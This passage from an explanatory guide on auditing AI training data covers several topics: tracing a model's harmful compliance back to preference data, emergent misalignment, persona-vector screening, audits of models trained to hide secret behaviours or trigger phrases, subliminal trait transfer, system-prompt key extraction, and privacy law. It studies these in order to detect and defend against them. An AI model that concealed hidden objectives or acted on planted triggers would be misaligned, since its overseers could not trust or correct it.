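According to Annamalai and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledged the risk from this kind of attack but commented on how feasible it would be. It said it was exploring better filters for personal information and tighter limits on access to Clio. In August 2026, however, it gave some outside researchers access in a pilot and published summaries from it. Anthropic also reported that outside testers "were unable to reidentify any users". Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit didn't consider a researcher, or a researcher's acquaintance, who plants chats before the analysis.

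Both findings can be correct, because they assume different attackers. Which finding applies to a system depends on whether the people who can read the summaries can also add chats. In a hospital, many employees could do both. A hospital that summarises its assistant's logs this way should restrict who sees the summaries and count staff members instead of messages towards the minimum cluster size, so that one person can't fill a cluster alone. It would still need to search the logs directly for rare events, because a system that drops small clusters would probably hide a single leaked phone number.

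## Tracing unsafe behaviour back to training data

A log can show that a model did something harmful, but not which training examples caused the behaviour. If an analyst can find those examples, the developer can remove them and retrain the model.

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traced a fault of this kind in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. The model normally refused harmful requests, but it complied about 7% of the time when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". An earlier version almost never did this. The developers had since trained the model on 378,341 pairs of answers to prefer one answer in each pair. GPT-4o had chosen the preferred answers, and in some pairs it had picked one that complied with a harmful request over one that refused. These pairs were accidental, unlike the poisoned examples described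 earlier.

An analyst can have three kinds of evidence that an example contributed to a fault:

- The example resembles the faulty behaviour.
- An attribution method, which estimates each example's effect on the behaviour, ranks it highly.
- The behaviour changes when the analyst removes the example and retrains the model.

Retraining the model without the suspected examples is the only way to test whether they caused the unsafe behaviour. An example can resemble the behaviour without contributing to it, and an attribution score is a prediction that may be wrong. Removing a single example rarely has a measurable effect, so analysts usually remove a whole group. This can show that the group contributed to the behaviour, but it doesn't identify which examples in the group were responsible.

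Xiao and Aranguri ranked the pairs in three ways. For each ranking, they removed the highest-ranked pairs and retrained the model. The table shows how often each retrained model complied with harmful requests. The rate was 7.6% when they removed nothing.

| How they chose the pairs | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Resemblance (toxicity, rated by a language model) | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
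| Attribution from gradients | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% |
| Attribution from hidden representations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The last method subtracted the model's average hidden representation of a harmless answer from its average for a harmful one. It then calculated the same difference for the two answers in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the direction of their difference matched that of the first. Ranking all the pairs this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for gradients and $500 for the toxicity ratings.

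All three rankings beat random removal, so the removed pairs contributed to the fault. The table is weaker evidence about which ranking is best, because the published confidence intervals reflect only the variation from the choice of test prompts. The results for random removal differ by 1.5 percentage points, which suggests that retraining also adds some variation.

Xiao and Aranguri also tried swapping the preferred and rejected answers instead of removing the pairs. Swapping the 30,000 pairs ranked highest by hidden representations lowered the rate to 1.7%, but swapping 30,000 random pairs also lowered it, to 5.0%. Nearly half of the improvement may therefore not have depended on which pairs were chosen. Swapping also reduced the model's score on a maths test from 72.5% to 68.2%, while removal left it almost unchanged.

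### How influence scores work

The gradient method in the table is a simplified form of an influence function, which estimates the effect of retraining without doing it. Let φ be a measure of the behaviour, such as the model's loss on a harmful answer. The influence of a training example z on φ is the rate at which φ would change if training gave z slightly more weight:

influence = −∇φ(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z, θ)

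Here θ is the model's weights and ℓ(z, θ) is its loss on z. The symbol ∇ denotes a gradient, which lists how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. H is the Hessian, a table of the total training loss's second derivatives, which describe how the loss curves. The product −H⁻¹∇ℓ(z, θ) estimates how the weights would move if z counted for more in training, and multiplying by ∇φ(θ) converts that movement into a change in the behaviour.

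Suppose a model has a single weight, θ, trained to be as close as possible to the numbers 1, 2 and 9. If the loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², training sets θ to their average, 4. If φ is θ itself, ∇φ is 1. The gradient of the loss on the number 9 is 4 − 9 = −5, and H is 3 because each number contributes 1. The influence of the 9 is therefore −1 × ⅓ × (−5), or about 1.67.

Removing the 9 lowers its weight in training from 1 to 0, so the formula predicts that θ will fall by 1.67, to 2.33. The true value is 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The predicted change is in the right direction but too small, because the formula assumes that the effect of a tiny change in weight grows in proportion to the size of the change. In this model, the error would be only 0.1% when removing one example in 1,000, but the predicted change would be 20% too small when removing a fifth of the data.

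Language models need rougher approximations. The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop before that. The Hessian of a model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so analysts use a compact approximation such as EK-FAC or leave H out and compare the gradients directly. Many also limit the calculation to weights trained with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small added matrices while the model's original weights stay fixed.

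Even with these shortcuts, influence functions are slow. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) needed 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, not counting the time spent on the Hessian. At that rate, scoring as many examples as OLMo 2 has preference pairs would take about five days.

### How well the scores predict retraining

The usual measure of an attribution method's accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) calculates it by training a model on each of 100 random subsets of the data. For each test example, the score is the rank correlation between the losses the method predicted and the actual losses. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

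Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, showed that older methods can be poor at predicting the effect of removing training data. When they removed a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images, the best existing methods' predictions had a correlation of about 0.25 with the true effect, compared with 0.96 for the paper's new method. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the older methods did no better than guessing, while the new method's correlation was 0.97.

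MAGIC is more accurate because it calculates the influence exactly, by tracing the effect of each example through every step of training. This requires the full training set-up, so an outsider with only the finished weights can't use it. The developer may also need to adjust the training procedure so that small changes to the data have predictable effects. Its results apply to one training run, with fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples. To learn how a new run would behave, the analyst has to average the results over several runs. Explaining many outputs with MAGIC takes a lot of compute, which *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) tries to reduce.

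These tests also don't show that MAGIC can predict the outcome of a safety investigation. They removed random examples and measured the loss on individual answers, whereas an investigator removes the most suspicious examples and measures how often the model misbehaves. The investigator still needs to retrain the model to confirm the result.

Different attribution methods can also give different results. Kowal and colleagues compared ordinary influence functions with a version that measures influence on a concept, such as "evil", instead of a particular answer. On three of four datasets, the correlation between the two was only 0.37 to 0.45. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could pick whichever method supports their claim about the data. As with membership tests, analysts should choose the method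 in advance and report results from at least one other type of method.

### Narrow data that causes broad faults

The training examples that cause a fault may be about a different subject from the fault itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code could make it give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They called this emergent misalignment. It didn't happen when the training prompts said the code was for educational purposes. A filter that only detects insecure code would treat both datasets the same, although only one causes the broader fault.

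In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They then asked the model 44 unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers. The share of answers judged misaligned rose from fewer than 5% before fine-tuning to about 45% afterwards.

They ranked the examples by influence and by harmfulness scores from WildGuard, a content filter. They then removed a fifth of the examples and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition.

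| Examples removed | Misaligned answers afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |
| Most harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 45% |
| Least harmful 20%, according to WildGuard | about 47% |

WildGuard separated good advice from bad with an AUC of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for the influence scores. But the table shows that it was worse than the influence scores at identifying which pieces of bad advice did the most damage.

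Removing the most influential fifth of the training examples lowered the misalignment rate by only about five percentage points. The remaining examples were enough to cause the fault, since training on a random 5% of the data (295 examples) produced as much misalignment as training on all of it. A removal test can therefore make a harmful group of examples look unimportant when other examples have the same effect. To check for this, the analyst can train a model on the suspicious group alone. Paulo and colleagues found that, compared with training on a random 10%, training on the most influential 10% raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and training on the least influential 10% lowered it by about 20 points.

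The rankings don't transfer well to other models. Influence scores from two training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for bad advice about cars, and sometimes negative for advice about careers or education. An analyst should therefore calculate the scores on the model under investigation. Paulo and colleagues also couldn't explain why some examples mattered more. The influential ones tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but selecting examples by these qualities worked less well than selecting them by influence score.

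### Screening data with persona vectors

Developers would rather find such data before they train on it. One way to do this is with persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's hidden representations that corresponds to a trait, such as being evil or sycophantic (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is the difference between the average representation of responses that show the trait and the average for responses that don't.

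To screen a training example with prompt x and answer y, the analyst also has the model write its own answer y′ to the same prompt. The score is

projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

where v is the persona vector and a is the model's hidden representation of a prompt and answer. A high score means that the training answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it should push the model towards the trait.

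Suppose two training answers both have a projection of 2.5 onto the vector for sycophancy. If the model's own answers to the same prompts have projections of 0.5 and 2.4, the scores are 2.0 and 0.1. The analyst would flag only the first example, because the model already answers the second prompt in much the same way.

According to Xiao and Aranguri, Chen and colleagues found that projections of training data correlated strongly with the resulting changes in behaviour. Kowal and colleagues tested the method separately on four datasets, each half harmless and half misaligned. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and had another model rate how evil its answers were. For bad medical advice and misaligned opinions, projection methods worked better than ordinary influence functions. Projection methods were less reliable for maths problems with incorrect solutions, where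 the mistakes have little obvious connection to being evil.

Projection difference is about eight times as fast as an influence function, taking 142 seconds for 1,000 examples. A simpler version leaves out the model's own answer and takes 57 seconds, but on the maths problems it sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples.

Kowal and colleagues also tried the simpler version on OpenAssistant, a collection of real conversations for training chatbots. Training on all the English conversations raised the model's evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that the method ranked as safest gave a score of 0.8, with no loss in the ability to follow instructions. The result is useful, but both scores are low, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on more dangerous data.

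Screening with persona vectors finds only the traits the analyst thought to look for. Some of the risk may also come from the model itself. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's hidden representations of test questions before fine-tuning could partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterwards.

### Audits with and without training data

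Analysts can also investigate a model without knowing what is wrong with it. In 2025, Marks and colleagues ran an auditing game at Anthropic in which investigators looked for a hidden objective that the organisers had trained into a model.

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) adapted this idea to measure how much access to training data helps. It tested eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with ordinary fine-tuning. An AI agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools and gave it a risk score. Basic content moderation didn't flag any of the harmful datasets.

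| What the agent could use | AUC | Harmful models detected at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models | 0.563 | 1.4% |
| Standard safety test | 0.761 | 19.4% |
| Training examples | 0.849 | 23.1% |
| Questions and training examples | 0.788 | 20.3% |
| Questions, training examples and an adapted safety test | 0.865 | 47.7% |
| All tools | 0.811 | 56.2% |

Reading the training examples helped the agent far more than questioning the models. It also helped the agent decide what to test. For example, if the agent found a possible trigger phrase in the data, it could add the phrase to the safety test's prompts.

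The 56.2% detection rate with all tools is less reliable than it looks, because the false-positive rate comes from only 100 audits of five harmless models. A single audit therefore accounts for 1%. If the threshold allows no false positives, the detection rate with all tools falls to 6.2%, while the agent with the adapted safety test still detects 45.3%. The agent with the adapted safety test is probably the better choice.

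*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger successor to the auditing game. It has 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or secret loyalty to a country. The researchers trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI agent that could only chat with a model identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts. Adding the best tool, which had the model continue plain text outside the chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

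That tool worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, where its success rate reached 86.6%. It may partly work by recovering those documents, much like the extraction tests described earlier. It helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations.

The agents in AuditBench couldn't search the training data, so the benchmark doesn't show how much that would have helped. It also can't measure false alarms, because every model has a hidden behaviour. An attempt counts as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses is right, so a real investigator would still have to work out which guess to believe.

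### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Reading the training data may not help at all if the harmful influence has no visible connection to the text. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 with an effect they called subliminal learning. The experiment has four steps:

1. Instruct a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any output that contains anything but numbers.
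3. Fine-tune a "student" model on these numbers.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often named the teacher's animal, although nothing in its training data mentioned animals. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several OpenAI models and in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, and also when the training data was code or written reasoning instead of numbers.

Later studies reproduced the effect but found that it depends on several conditions:

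- **The same base model.** *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes that the original study didn't observe the effect when teacher and student came from different models.
- **A suitable form of fine-tuning.** Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate sizes of the LoRA matrices and disappeared when they trained all the weights. They reproduced it in Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1.
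- **Similar prompts in training and testing.** With one LoRA size, a student named wolves in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same standing instructions as training. Without those instructions, the figure was 12.9%, close to the 8.9% of an untrained model.
- **A trait that the model represents strongly.** Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested 16 animals. If adding a vector for an animal to the model's hidden representations didn't make the model prefer that animal, the student generally didn't learn the preference either.

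Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile side effect of LoRA. This may be true of open models, but Cloud and colleagues got their most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. OpenAI hasn't published how that service trains models, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains those results too.

Blank and colleagues explain how a teacher model can pass on a preference through the numbers it writes. The instruction to love owls shifts the teacher's hidden representations in a certain direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student with the same base model can imitate those numbers by learning a similar shift, which also makes it favour owls. In a student with a different base model, the same shift would affect the numbers differently, so training on the teacher's numbers would not push the student towards it.

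The data therefore contains only a statistical trace of the trait. Blank and colleagues found that adding the right vector to the base model made it better at predicting the teacher's numbers. An analyst with the base model and a list of suspected traits could use this to test for each one. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies traits from the changes fine-tuning made to the student's weights, without needing the training data. It also cites researchers who recovered the trait from the data by searching for a prompt that would explain the data.

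An analyst who tests a student model's behaviour should also look for related traits. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often pick up a trait similar to the teacher's. Nief and colleagues found that students of a teacher model that preferred wolves often chose wolverines.

The analyst should also record where the data came from. If the hospital in the earlier example used a copy of its base model to write artificial discharge letters for training, the record should include the model's version and standing instructions, and at least some of the tests should use the same prompts as the training. Data written by people needs a record too if a model helped to select it. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a variant in which researchers select existing examples that agree with the teacher's preferences, instead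 of having the teacher write new ones.

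## Handling and reporting findings

An analyst who finds a leak may end up with a file of patients' phone numbers, working passwords or photographs of children. That file can be more dangerous than the original data, because the analyst has already done the searching. The 168 résumés that the CommonPool audit matched to real people had been scattered among 12.8 million entries until the auditors collected them. Most ways of protecting such a file also make the audit harder for others to check.

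### Storing and showing evidence

Hong and colleagues kept the images and anything that could lead back to them on a secure server. A row number is enough to find an image in a public list of links, so a spreadsheet of row numbers needs the same protection. Their university's ethics board had decided that, because the data came from the web, the audit wasn't research on human subjects, so ethics approval alone would not have led to these precautions.

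An analyst who only needs to count repeated phone numbers can replace each one with a keyed hash, a code that depends on a secret key. An ordinary hash isn't safe here because a computer can hash all 10 billion ten-digit numbers and look for matches.

Published results should be totals, with small groups merged, because a detail like "one leaked record from the HIV clinic in March" could identify a patient without naming anyone.

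Examples take more work to anonymize. Deleting the name from a caption such as "Maria, 9, smiling after her kidney transplant at St Anne's" doesn't help, because a search for the remaining words would find the page. Hong and colleagues paraphrased captions, replaced personal details and redacted images, then checked that searches for the altered text didn't return the original. They also added false details, a practice known as heavy disguise. Researchers who do this have to tell readers, or someone may treat the invented details as data.

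For suspected images of child sexual abuse, the analyst should get legal advice before downloading anything. An organisation with legal authority to hold such material can do the hash matching and confirm the matches.

| Precaution | What it costs in reproducibility | What the analyst can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| Secure storage | Others can't recheck the hits | The code, the sampling method and the dataset version |
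| Totals only | Others can't apply a different definition | Counts for each category and each filtering step |
| Altered examples | Others can't find the original or judge its label | The labelling rules and how often checkers agreed |
| Hash matching | Others can't repeat it without access to the hash lists | Which lists, on what date, and how many matches experts confirmed |
| Checking by a small trusted team | The sample is small, so the estimates are imprecise | The sample size and interval |

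### Why annotation can't simply be outsourced

Subramani and colleagues checked 1,750 detections themselves, 250 for each pairing of information type and detector. They rejected outsourcing because it would show private details to many more people, and they acknowledge that this kept their samples small. Paying an outside company to check thousands of detections would give narrower intervals.

Only about 61 of the hits from the researchers' own detector for phone numbers without a country code were real, and the largest model reproduced two of them, or about 3%. Estimating that rate to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,200 real numbers. Since about a quarter of the hits were real, that would mean checking about 5,000 hits, 20 times as many as the researchers did.

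Sending the text to a commercial language model for labelling is also outsourcing, because the provider receives the data. The analyst could instead run a model on the hospital's own machines and ask staff who already have access to the letters to check a sample. Showing them only the words around each hit would limit what they see, but recall couldn't be estimated that way.

### Who can fix a leak

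The right person to contact depends on where the data is.

| Location | Who can act | What they can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live credential | The service that issued it | Revoke it | A string that no longer works |
| Web page | The owner or host | Take the page down | Archives and copies on other sites |
| Corpus | The curator | Remove the entry and release a new version | Downloaded copies and trained models |
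| Model-sharing hub | The hub's operator | Remove or block the file | Downloaded copies |
| Model behind a service | The developer | Filter its answers, or retrain it without the data | The memorised data, if the developer only adds a filter |
| Model with public weights | The developer | Release a retrained version | Every downloaded copy of the old one |

Live credentials come first, because revoking a key makes every copy harmless at once. The page, corpus or hub still distributing the data comes next, followed by the developers of models trained on it. Publication comes last, since a report can lead attackers to anything still exposed. If a leak has already exposed patient data, the hospital also has to consider its duty to notify the regulator, generally within 72 hours under EU law.

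Deleting a corpus entry affects only future downloads. People had already downloaded CommonPool and its related datasets 2.2 million times by the time it was audited. Deleting an entry also doesn't reverse the changes that training on it made to a model's weights.

Deleting the original web page also leaves some of its data in the dataset. When Hong and colleagues downloaded their sample, 2.7 million of its images were no longer available, but the dataset still contained their captions, some of which could name the person in the picture.

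Curators and website owners can each say the other is responsible for removing private data. Hong and colleagues describe someone who found their own medical records in LAION-5B and asked to have them removed. A LAION author replied that the website was responsible, because LAION didn't host the images. The website did have to act, but removing the link from LAION-5B would also have kept new users from finding the records through the dataset.

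Anyone who has the old version of a dataset can compare it with the cleaned version and get a list of what the curator removed. Removing many harmless entries at the same time makes that list less useful. The developer should repeat the extraction test after retraining, since removing some personal information can make a model memorise more of what is left.

### What happened after past disclosures

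| Finding | What happened | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Working keys in Common Crawl | Service providers revoked or replaced several thousand | The archived pages, and possibly thousands of live keys |
| Abuse images linked in LAION-5B | LAION withdrew the dataset and released a cleaned version eight months later | Downloaded copies and trained models |
| Expired domains in image datasets | Six datasets published image hashes | Exposure for anyone who doesn't check the hashes |
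| Prompt caches shared between customers | At least five providers made changes | Sharing through relays, which a later study found |
| Topics visible in packet sizes | Four providers added fixes within about four months | Providers that declined or didn't reply |

Faults in a running service were the easiest to fix, because the provider could protect every customer by changing one system. Leaked files were harder to deal with, since nobody controls all the copies.

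The keys in Common Crawl were an exception because someone could revoke them. Leon explains that his company would have had to contact about 12,000 website owners, most of whom didn't know how their sites had been built and might have taken the warning for spam. Instead, the company contacted the service providers with the most affected users. Nearly 1,500 of the keys were for the email service Mailchimp, which could therefore deal with about an eighth of the total.

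Leon also argues that Common Crawl shouldn't have to redact secrets, because its purpose is to record the public web. His argument is reasonable for keys, which are harmless once revoked, but much less convincing for a home address or a diagnosis, which nobody can revoke.

### When a model counts as anonymous

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information about an identifiable person but not anonymous information. If a model's weights count as personal data, whoever holds them needs a legal basis for using them and may have to respond to requests for access or deletion.

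The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, set out a test in December 2024 for whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous, at the request of the Irish regulator. Under its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), it must be very unlikely that anyone could extract a person's data directly from the model or get it from a query, even by accident. Regulators should consider every method that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given its cost, the time it takes and the technology available. A model built to provide personal data, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

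The opinion's word for an acceptable likelihood is "insignificant", and it sets no percentage. But it does affect how an analyst should report results:

- The likelihood must be insignificant for every person in the training data, so a low average isn't enough. If 1.8% of patients' phone numbers are extractable, the other 98.2% don't make the model anonymous.
- The developer has to provide the evidence. A few failed prompts don't establish anonymity.
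- Inaccurate data that a model infers about someone can also be personal data. A study of memorisation has to exclude lucky guesses, but a regulator may still care about them, so the analyst should report the results with and without that correction.

The opinion also covers models that a developer trained unlawfully. If such a model still contains personal data, another company that wants to use it should first make appropriate checks, including on where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a violation. A published corpus audit could be part of those checks. If the developer makes the model truly anonymous before anyone deploys it, the unlawful training shouldn't affect the lawfulness of using it later.

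This area of law was still changing in October 2026. The 2024 opinion relies on anonymisation guidance from 2014, which the EDPB plans to replace with its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The public can comment on the draft until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft takes account of a September 2025 ruling by the EU's highest court, identified as EDPS v SRB in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's privacy regulator, the IDPC.

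In practice, the same dataset can be personal data for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone, according to the law firm Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). If this applies to models too, the assistant's weights could be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for a partner without the letters. The hospital shouldn't assume that it does, because under the 2024 opinion regulators should also consider people who might gain access to a model unintentionally. The legal definition of "personal data" could also change, since it was still under debate in the EU, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation* (2026).

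### "Publicly available" data

The GDPR still applies to personal data that was already public, even though dataset curators often use that fact to defend scraping. Its restrictions on sensitive information, such as a person's health or religion, have a narrow exception for information that the person has "manifestly" made public. The EDPB warns that being accessible online isn't enough to qualify.

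California's privacy law does exempt some public information, including government records, widely distributed media, and anything that a business reasonably believes a person lawfully made public. The law applies only to for-profit businesses that meet certain thresholds, so it wouldn't usually cover a university that compiles a dataset, but it could cover a company that trains a model on the dataset. The California column below assumes a company that the law covers.

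| Scraped item | GDPR | California |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé that its owner posted for anyone to read | Covered | Probably exempt |
| News report about a named patient | Covered, with stricter rules for health data | Probably exempt |
| Photograph from behind a login page | Covered | Covered |
| Leaked customer database on a public forum | Covered | Covered |

Hong and colleagues argue that a company can't rely on the California exemption for a huge scraped dataset, because automated crawling gives it no reasonable basis for believing that people made the data public themselves. This is their interpretation of the law, not a court ruling. They also found that one website, which supplied 0.4% of CommonPool's links, now requires a login. If it already required one when the curators collected the links, its images may never have been legally public. To settle such questions, an analyst needs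 to record how each page could be accessed on the date of collection.

The EDPB also published draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI in July 2026. According to *Anonymisation After SRB*, digidata's commentary on both drafts, the board accepts that companies often rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for scraping. But they must weigh that interest properly against people's rights, and should consider measures such as filtering or excluding some sources. GRC Report's *EDPB Draws Sharper Lines Around Anonymous Data & AI Web Scraping* adds that companies don't get a general exemption for collecting sensitive data by accident.

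### The EU's training data summaries

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. In the official template, developers list the main datasets and the most heavily scraped web domains, but not individual pages. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

A summary can help an analyst choose which corpora to search, but a website's inclusion in the summary doesn't prove that the developer trained on any particular page from that site.

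### Common faults in published research

Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Shadows*, reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. They looked for nine pitfalls and found at least one in every paper. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the cases. These seven pitfalls matter most for data analysis:

| Pitfall | Papers fully or partly affected | Papers probably affected |
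|---|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact model version | 62 | 0 |
| Applying results to models that weren't tested | 33 | 1 |
| Test data in the training data | 20 | 27 |
| Relying on one fixed or unsuitable prompt | 18 | 5 |
| Unchecked labels from a language model | 14 | 1 |
| Results that depend on irrelevant features | 5 | 17 |
| Scraped training data with no check for poisoning | 3 | 17 |

The "probably" column needs caution. For example, Evertz and colleagues put a paper in that column if its test data had been online before the model's training cutoff, which shows only that the model could have trained on the data. Two reviewers judged each paper, and their agreement was moderate (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

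Most of the papers didn't identify the model precisely, and none discussed this as a limitation. Versions of the same model can leak secrets at very different rates. Evertz and colleagues put a secret key in each model's instructions and made 1,000 attempts to extract it. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. They also compared versions of CodeLlama 7B that stored each weight in four bits to save memory. One supplier's version leaked the key in 58% of attempts and another's in 15%, although both leaked it in less than 20% without the compression. Readers therefore can't learn much from a leakage rate for "CodeLlama 7B" without knowing the exact file.

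Contaminated test data can also make a model look better than it is. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised a vulnerability detector's F1 score by 0.08 to 0.11. The F1 score combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1.

One of the study's conclusions is too strong. Evertz and colleagues gave seven models the first half of 100 descriptions of code changes from a public benchmark, and no model completed any of them. They call the results of this and similar tests strong evidence that the models hadn't trained on the benchmark. But the tests measured whether the models could reproduce the text, which a model may fail to do even if it trained on it, and even a true extraction rate of 3% could give no successes in 100 attempts. They also found no related pages in the Common Crawl archives listed in the GPT-3 paper, but that paper is from 2020 and most of the models are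 much newer.

### A model finding

The hospital's analyst could report the extraction test described at the start like this, with invented details for the version and date:

> The assistant's model can reproduce patients' phone numbers from its training letters. On 5 October 2026, the analyst tested version 1.2 (uncompressed weights, greedy decoding, document store disconnected) on 500 phone numbers chosen at random from the letters, using the text before each number as the prompt. The model returned 14 exactly. Five of these also appeared in control tests, which leaves nine, or 1.8% of the 500 (95% interval 0.9% to 3.4%). The analyst confirmed all 500 numbers by hand, but the scan that supplied them finds only about 90% of the phone numbers in the letters. The analyst did not test repeated sampling, longer prompts, names or diagnoses, or whether an outsider could obtain the text used as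 prompts. The hospital should not share these weights. It should replace phone numbers in the letters, fine-tune the base model again, repeat this test and delete the old weights. The 14 numbers are in a restricted file, not in this report.
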